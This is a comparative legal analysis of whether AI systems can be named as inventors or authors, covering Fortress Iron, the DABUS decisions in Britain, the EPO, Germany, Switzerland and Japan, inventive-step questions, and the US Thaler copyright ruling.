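Ben's company would probably put all three claims in a single patent, so it matters whether a defect in one could affect the others. Some lawyers think it could, because of *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case unrelated to AI that the Federal Circuit decided on 2 April 2026. Fortress Iron owned two patents on a railing made of vertical cables, and the applications had named the company's owner and an employee as the inventors, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026). After Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, it emerged that Lin and Huang, who worked at a Chinese company that handled Fortress's quality control, had also contributed to the design. Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors. It added Lin to the patents but could not find Huang.

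Section 256 of the Patent Act allows the correction of such mistakes. Under section 256(b), leaving out an inventor does not invalidate a patent "if it can be corrected", and a court can order the correction after notice to "all parties concerned" and a hearing. Fortress argued that Huang was not a party concerned, since being added could only benefit him. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) quotes Judge Lourie's answer that the notice and hearing are "a prerequisite to relief, not a mere formality". Nobody knew whether Huang would benefit, and the statute does not limit its protection to people with money at stake. Because Fortress could not notify Huang, the court could not order the correction. Judge Lourie called it the "necessary and opposite implication" of section 256(b) that a patent is invalid if it omits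 an inventor and the owner cannot correct the omission. Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor was enough, since section 101 offers a patent to "whoever" invents something, but the court answered that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all."

Fortress asked the court to reconsider in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed on 4 May. It argued that Huang had no rights left to protect, because under Chinese law they belonged to his employer, which had transferred them to Fortress. It added that the panel's reasoning would let any joint inventor destroy a patent by refusing to be named, even after giving up all rights in it. This is a serious objection. Fortress also disclosed that it had since found Huang and asked the USPTO to add him to the patents, which the Office had not yet done.

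Lawyers have inferred that the ruling about Huang extends to AI, but the court did not decide that. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* imagines a patent that names human inventors until litigation documents reveal that an AI system conceived the invention alone. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang in time. The owner in Crowell & Moring's scenario could not add the AI system, because of *Thaler v. Vidal*, and could not substitute another human, because no human conceived the invention. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* also considers the ruling important well beyond cases of missing humans. Lawyers can use the USPTO's 2024 notice to extend the argument to a single claim. In it, the USPTO wrote that inventorship is improper in any patent containing a claim to which no human contributed significantly, even if humans invented the other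 claims. If the owner cannot correct that error, the whole patent might be invalid.

The inference is convincing when an AI system conceived everything in the patent, but weaker for a patent like Ben's. *Fortress Iron* concerned an inventor missing from the list, and the Act defines a joint inventor as one of the "individuals" who made the invention. An AI system is not an individual, so leaving it off the list omits no one the Act requires. If Ben conceived the selection method, he belongs on the patent, and the list of inventors is complete even if nobody conceived the molecule. The claim to the molecule might then fail alone. Under section 253 of the Act, an invalid claim does not invalidate the others, and even under the 2024 notice, examiners were to reject defective claims individually. A court could still adopt the broader view, since *Fortress Iron* treats correct inventorship as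 a condition of the whole patent.

A company may also be unable to show which of its staff conceived an invention. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes AI-assisted projects whose records show a great deal of human activity but not who had the decisive idea. This is closer to what happened in *Fortress Iron*, because there may be a human inventor whom the owner cannot identify. Companies therefore have a reason to record what each person had in mind before the model answered.

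An analysis in the National Law Review suggests that owners who discover a mistake before they sue can seek reissue, in which the USPTO replaces a defective patent, if an omitted inventor cannot be found despite a genuine search. The owner may then be able to file a substitute statement in place of the missing inventor's declaration. That would help a company in Fortress's position, but a claim that a model conceived alone would still have no human inventor. The 2024 notice told applicants to cancel or amend such claims.

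## Britain, the European Patent Office, Germany and Switzerland: finding a human to name

European patent offices also require a human inventor, but they rarely check whether the person named on the form qualifies. In the United States, a competitor can challenge a patent for naming the wrong inventors. In Britain and Germany, such challenges are largely limited to people who claim the invention as their own, so a lot depends on what the applicant writes on the form. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and at the European Patent Office (EPO), and lost in all four. He then tried naming himself. Courts in Germany and Switzerland allowed this, but a judge in London did not.

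### Britain: the inventor is a natural person

Section 13(2) of the Patents Act 1977 requires an applicant to name the person he believes made the invention. If he is not the inventor, he must also indicate how he acquired the right to the patent. The law treats the application as withdrawn if he has not done this within sixteen months. Thaler told the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) that DABUS was the inventor and that he had the right to the patent because he owned DABUS.

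On 20 December 2023 the five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both answers. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, held that the deviser must be a natural person, because the rules on who may receive a patent and on the inventor's right to be named on it cannot be read any other way. Thaler could not claim the patent by owning the machine, because on his own account there was no inventor through whom he could claim.

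Lord Kitchin stressed that the court was not deciding whether inventions that AI systems make on their own should be patentable, or whether the term "inventor" ought to cover machines. He described these as policy questions about the purpose of patents, the need to encourage innovation and the monopoly to offer in return for disclosure, and added that rapid progress in AI might have made them more important since Thaler applied. He agreed with Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing of the Court of Appeal that Parliament would have to amend the Act before anyone could patent a machine's invention. For now, British patent law recognises only humans as inventors, although the country's copyright law has a category for computer-generated works.

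### Lord Justice Birss and the honest applicant

The Court of Appeal had ruled against Thaler by two votes to one in *Thaler v Comptroller* (September 2021). The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Birss, agreed that an inventor must be a person but would have let the applications go ahead. He called the case an object lesson in "the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour" and thought it was mainly about how a patent office should process a form.

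Birss started with the law that the 1977 Act replaced. Under the Patents Act 1949, an applicant had to name the true inventor, and a company that had taken over an inventor's rights had to file the inventor's written assent. Anyone could ask for a patent to be revoked because the applicant had not been entitled to apply. In 1970 the Banks Committee, which reviewed the British patent system, reported complaints that employers could not always tell exactly who had invented something and could lose the patent through an honest mistake. The committee noted that the Patent Office could not check such declarations, and recommended that applicants simply name the people they believed to be the inventors.

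Birss read section 13(2) as carrying out that recommendation, so an applicant only has to state his genuine belief about who the inventor is. Thaler believed that no person had made the inventions and explained why, so on Birss's reading the office could leave the inventor's name off the patent. Birss wrote that all inventors are people, but "it does not follow that all inventions have a person who invented them".

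Birss treated Thaler's claim to the right in the same way. The office had to check only that Thaler's explanation, if correct, would entitle him to the patent. Thaler said the owner and operator of an inventive machine has the right to patent what it produces. If the law contains such a rule, his claim was complete. Birss did not decide whether it does, but he saw no insurmountable barrier. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads the design that DABUS produced and patents it. Thaler could sue the burglar for breach of confidence, and it would be odd if a court that upheld his complaint could not also find that he had the better claim to the patent.

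Birss admitted that Thaler's claim might never be tested in court. Under the 1977 Act, only someone who has already established a better right to the patent can have it revoked for lack of entitlement, usually within two years. Birss thought Parliament had accepted this consequence when it simplified the system.

The Supreme Court accepted part of this. Lord Kitchin agreed that the bar is "relatively low", because the UKIPO cannot investigate every claim, and that it should not look into "genuine and plausible" statements. An applicant who does not know who the inventor was, or who makes an honest mistake about it, can still get a patent. Thaler was neither unsure nor mistaken. The UKIPO assumed that the facts he stated were true, and on those facts he had no right to a patent.

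Birss has the stronger argument about the history, which Lord Kitchin said he had not needed to examine in detail. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys also supported his reasoning. But section 13(2) requires the applicant to identify a person, and Birss had to accept an explanation of why there was none as enough. He would also have required the office to accept an ownership claim even though it could see, without any investigation, that the claim had no basis in law. A low standard is easier to defend for facts the office cannot check than for a legal theory stated on the form.

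The majority's approach is harsh on candid applicants. Birss pointed out that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor, the office would have accepted this at face value and granted the patents.

### Thaler's change of mind

Two days after the Supreme Court ruling, Thaler filed a new form naming himself as the inventor, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The form was for a different case, the British branch of his international application, and on it he wrote that the inventions were "conceived autonomously by DABUS" and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The UKIPO's hearing officer, Andrew Bushell, rejected the form, citing clear evidence on file that Thaler "has never believed he is the inventor", as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports.

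Thaler appealed, and on 1 September 2025 Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, ruled against him in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Tappin held that Thaler had filed his divisional application (a new application split off from an earlier one) too late. On the form, Mondaq's *Thaler's AI patent application confirmed as deemed withdrawn in the UK* explains that Thaler had not changed his mind about the facts but said the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. Tappin did not consider this a "logical" change of belief, and held that the UKIPO was entitled to treat the new statement as defective. Keystone Law, which acted for Thaler, commented that his past statements had proved fatal. Thaler then sought permission to appeal, which Tappin dealt with in a second judgment on 21 November 2025 (Lambert, 2025,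 *The End of DABUS?*).

Tappin's decision follows from the Supreme Court's judgment. Lord Kitchin's remark that the outcome might have been different concerned an applicant who says that he invented something using DABUS as a tool. Thaler changed the name on the form to his own but still maintained that DABUS had done all the devising. The Supreme Court had just held that the inventor is the person who devises the invention, so on his own account Thaler was not the inventor.

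The decision is also narrower than it looks. Mondaq's *UK High Court reaffirms AI cannot be inventor* concludes that an applicant who has clearly credited an AI system alone cannot later switch to a human. That may be too broad, because Tappin objected that the applicant had changed his belief about who the inventor was without changing his belief about the facts. An applicant who found, say, laboratory notes showing that an engineer had worked out the key feature would have a much better reason to change the form. The ruling has little bearing on someone who uses an AI system and names herself as the inventor from the start.

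### The European Patent Office and the owner who may name himself

The EPO grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a treaty that covers most of Europe, and each patent takes effect separately in the member countries. Article 81 requires an application to designate the inventor. An applicant who is not the inventor must also state where their right to the patent comes from. Under Article 60(1), that right belongs to the inventor "or his successor in title".

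Thaler first told the EPO that he had acquired the right to the patent from DABUS as its employer. Nine days later he said instead that he was its successor in title. The office refused the application, and he appealed to its Legal Board of Appeal with two alternative requests. The board rejected both in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021).

The main request named DABUS as the inventor. The board held that "inventor" in the Convention has its ordinary meaning, a person who invents, and that Article 60(1) gives the inventor a right, which only someone with legal capacity can hold. Thaler argued that the public should know how an invention came about. The board replied that the Convention gives the public no right to know this, since inventors may ask the office to leave their names out. An applicant may explain the machine's role in the description of the invention.

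The second request named no inventor and said that Thaler had the right as the owner and creator of DABUS. The board accepted that the duty to name an inventor exists for the inventor's benefit, so it arguably does not apply if there is no human inventor. Birss had reached a similar conclusion about British law three months earlier. But the applicant must still state the origin of his right, and an owner cannot succeed to a right that the machine never had. The board described its check of this statement as purely formal. It assumes that the statement is true and asks whether Article 60(1) covers the situation described. A British or Australian rule giving the right to whoever possesses an invention would make no difference, because it could apply only to national patents.

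The board acknowledged that this left a gap. How an invention was made appears not to affect whether it is patentable, so an AI system's invention is arguably patentable under Article 52 even though Article 60 gives nobody the right to the patent. The board left it to lawmakers to decide whether this was a real problem. It doubted that the gap did applicants much harm, because it knew of no case law that would stop "the user or the owner" of the machine from naming himself as inventor.

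Thaler's team described this as a path forward in the Artificial Inventor Project's *European Patent Office Legal Board of Appeal Issues Decision in J08/20 DABUS*. The decision is weak support for that view, because the board said only that it knew of no obstacle to naming a user or owner as inventor. It did not decide that users or owners are inventors, or what they would have to do to become inventors. Its mention of the owner is surprising, since it had just held that owning DABUS did not give Thaler the right to a patent by succession. Thaler later named himself as inventor in a European application, and the EPO refused that one too.

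For an ordinary applicant, the remark matters less than Rule 19(2), under which the EPO does not verify whether the designation of the inventor is accurate. A chemist who names herself and does not mention the model she used will not have to defend that designation at the EPO. If someone else says the invention is his, a national court decides the dispute and must apply Article 60(1).

### Germany: a significant influence on the result

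German law also requires a named inventor. Thaler offered the German courts four versions of his application for the food container, in order of preference:

| Thaler's proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| DABUS as inventor, care of Thaler | Refused, because an inventor must be a natural person |
| No inventor | Refused, because the law requires one and it is possible to name one |
| Thaler as inventor, with a sentence in the description saying that DABUS created the invention | Refused, because it left unclear who the inventor was |
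| Thaler as inventor, with a note on the form saying that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted |

The Federal Patent Court accepted the fourth version in November 2021. The patent office's president and Thaler both appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected both appeals in *DABUS* (11 June 2024). The judges gave the usual reason for excluding machines, that becoming an inventor brings rights. German law gives the inventor the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition.

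The judges then explained why an applicant who thinks an AI system made the main contribution can still truthfully name a human inventor. German courts had already held, in cases about joint inventors, that a person's contribution does not need to be inventive itself. They do not count contributions that did not influence the overall success, or work done on another person's instructions. Applying this to AI, the judges held that a human contribution is enough if it "has significantly influenced the overall success".

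Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI cannot be named as inventor* makes the threshold sound lower than this by saying that the human influence need not be "inventive or substantial". It is right that the influence need not be inventive. But the German text of the Bundesgerichtshof's *DABUS* (2024) requires the contribution to have "wesentlich beeinflusst" the result, which means significantly or substantially influenced it.

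The judges did not say which activities meet this standard. They listed the candidates that legal writers had proposed:

- making, owning or possessing the system;
- special programming or training;
- starting the search that led to the invention;
- checking the system's proposals and choosing among them.

They declined to decide whether the first of these is enough or whether the person needs a closer connection with the invention. In their view, the answer did not matter because no system currently known to science looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence", so there will always be some human contribution from which a court can derive an inventor.

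This step is weaker than the rest of the ruling. Someone always builds an AI system, trains it and switches it on, so the statement about science is safe if any preparation counts. But the judges left open whether remote preparation is enough. Suppose a later court decides that the inventor must have steered the search or chosen among the results, and a company leaves an AI system to pick its own problems and file its own reports. There might then be no inventor, despite plenty of human preparation. The judges could be sure of finding an inventor only if they were willing to accept a fairly distant contribution.

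The judges treated the two notes about DABUS differently, and the wording mattered a great deal. One note said that Thaler had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, which presented DABUS as his tool and left him clearly the inventor. The judges called this information legally irrelevant and saw no reason to refuse the application over it. The other note said that DABUS had created the invention, which could be read as retracting what the form said. It also failed because Thaler proposed it at a stage when German law allows only limited changes to the description. The EPO's board had been less strict about descriptions, but it was not considering a sentence that contradicted the form.

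By this standard, the form that Thaler filed in Britain in December 2023 would probably have failed in Germany too, since he named himself on it and then denied being an inventor in the usual sense. The British and German decisions differed in how they treated his earlier statements. In London, the statements were evidence of what he believed, which matters under section 13(2). The German judges saw inventorship as a legal assessment of what people did. They ruled that the patent office cannot check this assessment while processing an application, and they did not hold Thaler's earlier insistence on DABUS against him.

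### Switzerland: recognising what the machine has found

The German judges accepted Thaler's name on the form without deciding that he was the inventor. On 26 June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that he was (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025).

Thaler filed the Swiss application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty and argued that the treaty obliged the Swiss patent office to accept the declaration naming DABUS, an argument that had worked in South Africa. The judges disagreed, because a declaration naming an AI system as the inventor gave the office enough reasonable doubt to ask questions. They also refused to let Thaler name DABUS or leave the inventor out, because the implementing rules require the inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, and the Patents Act plainly requires the applicant to name an inventor.

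That left Thaler's third choice, himself. The judges identified four points at which people usually contribute to an AI system's invention: supplying data, training the system, using it and recognising what it has produced. Legal writers disagree about which matters most, with some favouring the person who assembles the data in an original way and others the user who sets the task. According to the judges, the prevailing view favours the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. They found this understandable, because patentability depends on the result and not on how someone reached it, and even an accidental discovery can be patented.

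The judges rejected Thaler's argument that he was the inventor because he owned the software. They agreed with critics that paying for the means of developing an invention does not make anyone its inventor. Some writers support Thaler's argument because there would be no invention without the owner's money.

Thaler said that DABUS had found the solutions without user input and without his setting it a problem. The patent office replied that this was technically impossible, but did not explain what else a human must have done. The judges doubted Thaler's account but left the point open, because the undisputed facts were enough to treat him as the inventor. He had helped supply the data and train DABUS, and he had passed the finished result to his patent attorneys. The judges inferred from this last step that he had recognised it as a protectable invention. They ordered the office to resume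 examining the application with Thaler as the inventor. Because this outcome was only his third choice, they treated him as having won one-sixth of the case, and he had to pay 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs.

The inference about recognition is generous. In the passage the judges quoted, Thaler said only that the system turned its ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". He had told the EPO that DABUS itself identified the novelty of the inventions, so if recognising an invention makes someone its inventor, that evidence pointed to the machine.

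The judges set no general test for inventorship. They said that the exact contribution could largely remain open, and that it is natural to treat someone as an inventor at least if that person made several relevant contributions. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), gives a simpler version, in which a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI process, recognising the result as patentable and applying for the patent. The judgment supports this as a description of Thaler's case, but it does not make all three steps necessary. The decision was open to appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

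### A low threshold or an attribution rule

Britain probably demands the most from a human inventor. In a 2007 case that the Supreme Court followed, Lord Hoffmann described the inventor as the natural person who "came up with the inventive concept". Contributing something to the claims is not enough if it was already known. No judge in Thaler's cases had to apply this test to a person who claimed to have invented something with an AI system. The EPO's board set no standard for the human contribution.

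Ana, a chemist, gave a model data on tumour cells, asked it for any cancer therapy and had the compound it proposed made and tested. She probably did not conceive the compound under American law, and she would struggle to show that she came up with the inventive concept under British law. A German court could well find that she had significantly influenced the search's success, because she supplied the data, started the search and checked the result. Her case looks stronger still in Switzerland, because she also recognised what the model had found. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* (2025) rightly calls the Swiss approach lenient. The American patent office warned in its 2024 guidance that recognising the value of a model's output may not make someone an inventor, whereas recognition is the decisive act under the prevailing Swiss view.

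An attribution rule goes further than a low threshold, because it can credit a person who did not shape the output. Neither Germany nor Switzerland formally has such a rule. German law requires a significant influence on the result. The accepted note, that Thaler had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, resembles the Indian copyright rule on the person who "causes the work to be created", but the judges called the note legally irrelevant, so they did not adopt causing as the test. The Swiss judges relied on what Thaler had contributed and doubted that ownership could be enough.

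In practice, the German position comes close to treating anyone willing to sign the form as the inventor. The office does not check the name, and the judges assumed that there will always be a human whose contribution counts. The remedies they mentioned, transfer of the application and correction of the name, are available only to people who claim to be the true inventors. If a machine did the work, there may be no such person, so an applicant whose influence was slight could keep the patent. The same is broadly true of a British applicant who names herself from the start, despite Britain's stricter definition of an inventor.

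The Swiss ruling comes closer to an attribution rule in substance. On Thaler's account, he neither set the problem nor suggested the solution, though his data and training influenced what DABUS could produce. The judges asked whether he had done enough in the whole process, not whether his data and training had shaped this particular container, and they counted an act that came after the invention was finished. In effect, they attributed the invention to the person who trained the machine and noticed what it had made. A mere investor would still not count as the inventor, and presumably neither would a clerk who forwarded the output without understanding it.

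The approach could be hard to apply when different people fill these roles. A company that uses a commercial model supplies the prompt and recognises the result, while engineers at the model's developer did the training. If training counts, those engineers might claim to be joint inventors of things their customers discover. The German list refers to "special" training measures, which suggests work aimed at the particular problem and would exclude most of these engineers. The Swiss judges referred to training without that limit. Neither court had to choose between rival candidates, because Thaler had built, trained and owned DABUS and had sent its results to his lawyers.

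## Japan: the courts refuse and leave the question to the legislature

In Japan Thaler refused to name any human as inventor, although he eventually offered his own name in Germany and Switzerland. The Japanese judges therefore had to decide whether their law allows a patent on an invention that no human made. They held that it does not, and that only the legislature could change this.

### From the 2020 filing to the Supreme Court

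Thaler's international application counted in Japan as a Japanese application filed on 17 September 2019. To proceed, he had to submit a further document with the inventor's name and address. On 5 August 2020 he submitted it, naming the inventor as "DABUS, the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention". He had faced no questions about the inventor in South Africa because he used the international route, but Japanese law requires the name again at this stage. In July 2021 the Commissioner of the Japan Patent Office gave him two months to name a natural person. Thaler replied that nothing in the Patent Act forbids naming an AI system, and in October the Commissioner dismissed the application.

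Thaler asked for an administrative review, lost, and sued in March 2023. The Tokyo District Court ruled against him on 16 May 2024. According to Japan's summary of the case for WIPO, the judges relied partly on the Intellectual Property Basic Act, which describes inventions as things produced "through creative activities by human beings". They also reasoned that only someone able to hold rights can receive a patent. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, adds that the judges saw further problems with a machine inventor, such as how long its patent should last.

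The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) dismissed Thaler's appeal on 30 January. The Supreme Court ended the case on 4 March 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software and the law, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal and that the High Court's judgment is now final. However, the Japan Patent Office's *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2026), a paper on possible changes to the patent system, describes the decision as a refusal to accept the case for review. If so, the Supreme Court did not itself rule on who can be an inventor.

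### No right without a human inventor

Japanese law recognises a "right to be granted a patent", which exists before the patent does. It normally belongs to the inventor, who can transfer it. The High Court stressed that this right exists only because the Patent Act creates it, and found two provisions that do so. Article 29(1) allows "a person that invents an invention" to obtain a patent. Article 35(3) lets an employer hold the right from the outset if an agreement or workplace rule made in advance provides for this.

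Neither Article 29 nor Article 35 covers a machine. The judges read "person" in Article 29 as someone with the legal capacity to hold rights, which rules out DABUS but not a company. Article 35 rules out companies as inventors because its term for employers includes corporations but its term for employees doesn't. The judges also found support in the Act's rules on names. Applicants and patent owners must give either a *shimei*, the full name of a human, or a *meishō*, the name of an organisation, while inventors must give a *shimei*.

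Thaler argued that nothing in Article 29 denies the right to a patent for an invention made by AI. Justice Beach had found a similar silence persuasive in Australia. The Japanese judges counted the silence against Thaler, because only a statute can create the right, and the statute neither creates it for AI inventions nor specifies who would own it.

Thaler also pointed out that British, Australian and New Zealand law limits who can first own the right, while the Japanese Act has no such provision. The judges answered that the Act as a whole has the same effect. They are probably right, since employers would hardly need a special rule if the right could initially belong to anyone. But they had to infer the limit from the Act's structure, while the British judges could rely on the words "and to no other person".

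Thaler repeated his argument about a tree and its fruit, this time under the Civil Code, to show that he owned the right to a patent. The judges replied that an AI system is not a tangible object, so nobody can own it in the Code's sense, and that the right to a patent is not a product of using a thing. Thaler might have answered the tangibility objection by relying on the computer that runs DABUS, but he would still have faced the judges' broader view that only the Patent Act or another specific statute can define property rights in information.

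He also invoked the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, which requires members to offer patents for inventions that are new, inventive and useful in industry. The judges noted that the treaty does not define "invention". Since AI systems could not invent autonomously until recently, the judges did not read the treaty as requiring members to protect what such systems produce.

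The Act defines an invention as "a highly advanced creation of technical ideas utilizing the laws of nature", without mentioning who creates it. The High Court did not decide whether this definition covers a machine's output. The judges said that even if it does, the Act provides no way to patent that output. This left the definition for the policy review to consider.

### Why a patent might be the wrong right

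Thaler repeated his argument that patents on machine-made inventions encourage innovation and disclosure. The judges did not reject it, but they thought the legislature should weigh it. They wrote that a patent is "not a heaven-sent natural right" but an instrument of industrial policy. Okumura, a Japanese patent attorney, observes in *No AI Inventors* (2025) that the High Court emphasized legislative policy more than the District Court had.

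The British Supreme Court had also left the policy to Parliament, but the Japanese judges were more specific about why the existing right might not fit AI inventions. They listed the 20-year term, injunctions and damages that come with an ordinary patent, all of which the legislature designed for human inventors. The judges also cited a 2016 government committee, which had warned that AI can keep producing far more information than humans can. The committee feared that if the law treated that output like human work, those who control AI might monopolise a vast amount of knowledge and leave humans little to create that a machine had not already produced.

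The judges suggested no alternative to a patent. A legislature could vary the features they listed, for example by granting a shorter term, or a right to royalties without the power to stop others from using the invention. But the judges' argument does not show that a weaker right would be better. It rests mainly on a forecast from 2016, and a large volume of machine output would matter less if most of it failed the ordinary tests for a patent.

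Thaler also warned that applicants would name a human who was not the inventor. He said nobody could then have the patent invalidated in a Patent Office trial, because only the person who holds the right to the patent can request a trial on that ground. The judges accepted that the law had not foreseen this, but noted that an examiner can refuse an application on the same ground and that a company accused of infringement can use it as a defence. A false name is therefore riskier in Japan than in Britain or Germany, where a competitor usually cannot raise the point. The examiner or competitor would still have to find out that the name was false, and Japan does not require applicants to disclose that they used AI.

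### The policy review

In March 2024 a Deloitte Tohmatsu Financial Advisory study for the Patent Office found no particular reason to change patent protection immediately. In June 2025 the government adopted the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2025* (2025). By then it wanted to move faster. It wanted the Patent System Subcommittee, which advises on changes to patent law, to reach conclusions "as soon as possible", and it was prepared to amend the law.

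The 2025 programme mostly considered which people could count as inventors when AI is used. Under the conventional Japanese test, an inventor is someone who made a creative contribution to completing the distinctive part of the invention. The government asked whether this could include developers who select a model's training data or fine-tune it, users who write the prompts, and people who confirm that the result works. It hoped that recognising developers as inventors would encourage AI development and help offset a decline in the number of researchers, but worried that shared rights would make patented inventions harder to use. Under Article 33 of the Patent Act, people who share the right to be granted a patent need each other's consent to transfer their shares. A drug company might therefore need a model developer's consent to sell its own share.

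The subcommittee concentrated on three questions:

- whether the Act's definition of "invention" includes what an AI system invents autonomously;
- who the inventor is when people use AI;
- whether AI output can count as prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge a new application.

*AI発明の保護に関して*, a Japan Patent Office study completed in March 2026, draws on interviews with 11 companies and research institutes and five legal experts. The companies disagreed about protecting autonomous inventions. Drug makers argued that even if an AI system found a compound with no human involvement, turning it into a medicine would take enormous investment, which they could not recover without a patent. Electronics and communications companies feared that wealthy foreign AI developers would obtain huge numbers of patents. Drug makers' costs come mainly after the invention and do not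 depend on whether a person or an AI made it, which is a reason to doubt that a single weaker right would suit every industry.

Most of the legal experts thought the existing definition of "invention" could cover autonomous inventions. Some advised against amending the law to exclude them, because the requirement of a human inventor already prevents a patent and Japan might want to respond if other countries start to protect such inventions. An exclusion could also affect businesses that were already using an invention when someone else applied to patent it. The law lets these businesses keep using it, and most of those interviewed wanted this to apply when the business's own AI system had made the invention.

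Eight of the 11 companies and institutes wanted to keep the existing test of who is an inventor. Many asked for official guidance on applying it to AI, but many also worried that clear guidance would show that nobody in their projects qualified as an inventor. This suggests that some of them benefit from the current vagueness. Some experts saw less need for guidance after the American patent office withdrew its own detailed version.

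None of those interviewed wanted to disregard prior art merely because an AI system had produced it. Companies were more concerned that AI could publish large quantities of unreliable technical information. Japanese examiners already disregard a published product if it is not clear that a skilled person could make it, and most interviewees thought this rule was enough.

The government has since shown less urgency. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters' *知的財産推進計画２０２６* (2026), the government programme adopted on 12 June, asked the subcommittee to continue its work while following international trends, and no longer mentioned amending patent law. Four days later the Patent Office proposed that the subcommittee keep studying what AI can do, how likely autonomous invention is, and what other countries are planning. This is the Office's most recent position. One electronics company had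 told the Office that AI could not yet invent without extensive human involvement, an opinion that may soon be out of date. Waiting for other countries could take a long time, since courts in several of them have also left the matter to lawmakers.

South Korea has reached much the same position. Thaler lost at first instance and again in the Seoul High Court, which held that only natural persons can be inventors. In June 2026 the country's intellectual property ministry warned applicants that a patent on an AI-made invention is invalid without a human contribution, as Yang (2026) reports in *AI가 만든 발명, 사람 기여 없으면 특허 무효*.

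### Inventive step when everyone has a model

An applicant who uses AI and names a human as inventor avoids the rule that defeated Thaler, but the invention must still involve an inventive step. Under Article 29(2) of Japan's Patent Act, that depends on whether a skilled person could easily have made the invention, so naming a human does not help meet the requirement.

The standard rises if the skilled person's ordinary tools include AI. In *AI により生成された発明の特許性*, a comparison of Japanese, European and American law, Ramalho points out that an invention that is not obvious to a skilled person may be obvious to someone using a similar AI system. An examiner might tell Ana, the chemist who asked a model for any cancer therapy in her data, that her compound was easy to find if other chemists could get it by asking a similar model the same question. Her best answer might be that her data were confidential,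 because examiners start from public knowledge and other chemists would not have had the data.

Ben, who gave the model a target, a mechanism and a selection rule, has a different problem. Under American law, he could argue that he conceived the molecule before the model produced it, because finding it from his instructions was routine. The more convincing that argument is, the more easily a competitor could argue that the molecule was obvious. A chemist who worked without AI could face the same objection, because obviousness depends on what a skilled person could have done with the usual tools.

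AI output also makes the standard harder to meet by adding to the prior art. A company could publish thousands of machine-written designs, and any that a skilled person could carry out might defeat a later application. Countries differ on who must prove whether a doubtful document would work. American examiners presume that a document describing the whole invention would work unless the applicant proves otherwise.

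A higher standard would be difficult to apply fairly. An examiner in 2026 who tests a 2023 application on a current model may easily find an answer that no chemist could have found at the time. Models also differ, and a company with a powerful private model might patent things that skilled people with ordinary models could not find. That would reward the concentration of AI capacity that worried the 2016 committee. In chemistry, a model's prediction may still need to be tested by experiment, so a long list of candidates does not necessarily make the successful one obvious.

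Sekiguchi (2025), in *Japan's AI inventorship bar leaves inventive step issues unsettled*, expects the skilled-person standard to determine how much human ingenuity still counts. The Patent Office's 2025 paper for the subcommittee's April meeting reports that members raised novelty and inventive step early in the review, but the three main questions address inventive step only through prior art. Maeda (2026), in the law journal article *AIと特許法*, traces the division between inventive step and inventorship to a 2025 research report, which classed the first among existing problems that AI makes worse and the second among problems specific to AI. The classification is reasonable, but the inventive-step standard is likely to matter more than the DABUS ruling to applicants who never intended to name a machine.

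## United States copyright: no human author, no right

American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and that word decided Thaler's patent case, but the Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". When Thaler asked the federal courts to overturn the US Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the judges had to work out from the rest of the Act whether an author must be human. They held that an author must be, and because Thaler himself credited the picture to his Creativity Machine, they had little else to decide. So far, mostly the Copyright Office has had to say how much a person must contribute to a picture made with AI.

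### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

Thaler applied in May 2019, and the Office refused. He twice asked it to reconsider, confirming each time that the work lacked "traditional human authorship". Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed her decision on 18 March 2025.

Judge Millett, who wrote the appeal judgment, listed provisions that are hard to apply to a machine:

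- **Ownership:** a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to hold property.
- **Term:** the right normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- **Inheritance:** when an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren take over the author's right to cancel an earlier transfer of the copyright.
- **Signature:** an owner can transfer a copyright only by signing a document.
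- **Nationality:** the Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
- **Intention:** a joint work exists only if its authors intend their contributions to merge into one whole.

She added that wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who may have them repaired.

No single provision settles whether an author must be human, since someone without children, for example, can still be an author. Companies are a harder case because they have no spouse or natural lifespan, yet under the Act an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff create. The copyright then lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. The judges answered that the employer only takes over a human's authorship. This reading relies heavily on the word "considered", but it fits the rule's purpose of deciding who owns what an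 employee has made.

Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The Copyright Office's Review Board replied that he had no contract with it. Judge Howell thought the machine had nothing to transfer because the picture had never qualified for copyright. The appeal judges reasoned similarly. The Act protects only "original works of authorship", which a human has to create, and this also applies to works made by employees.

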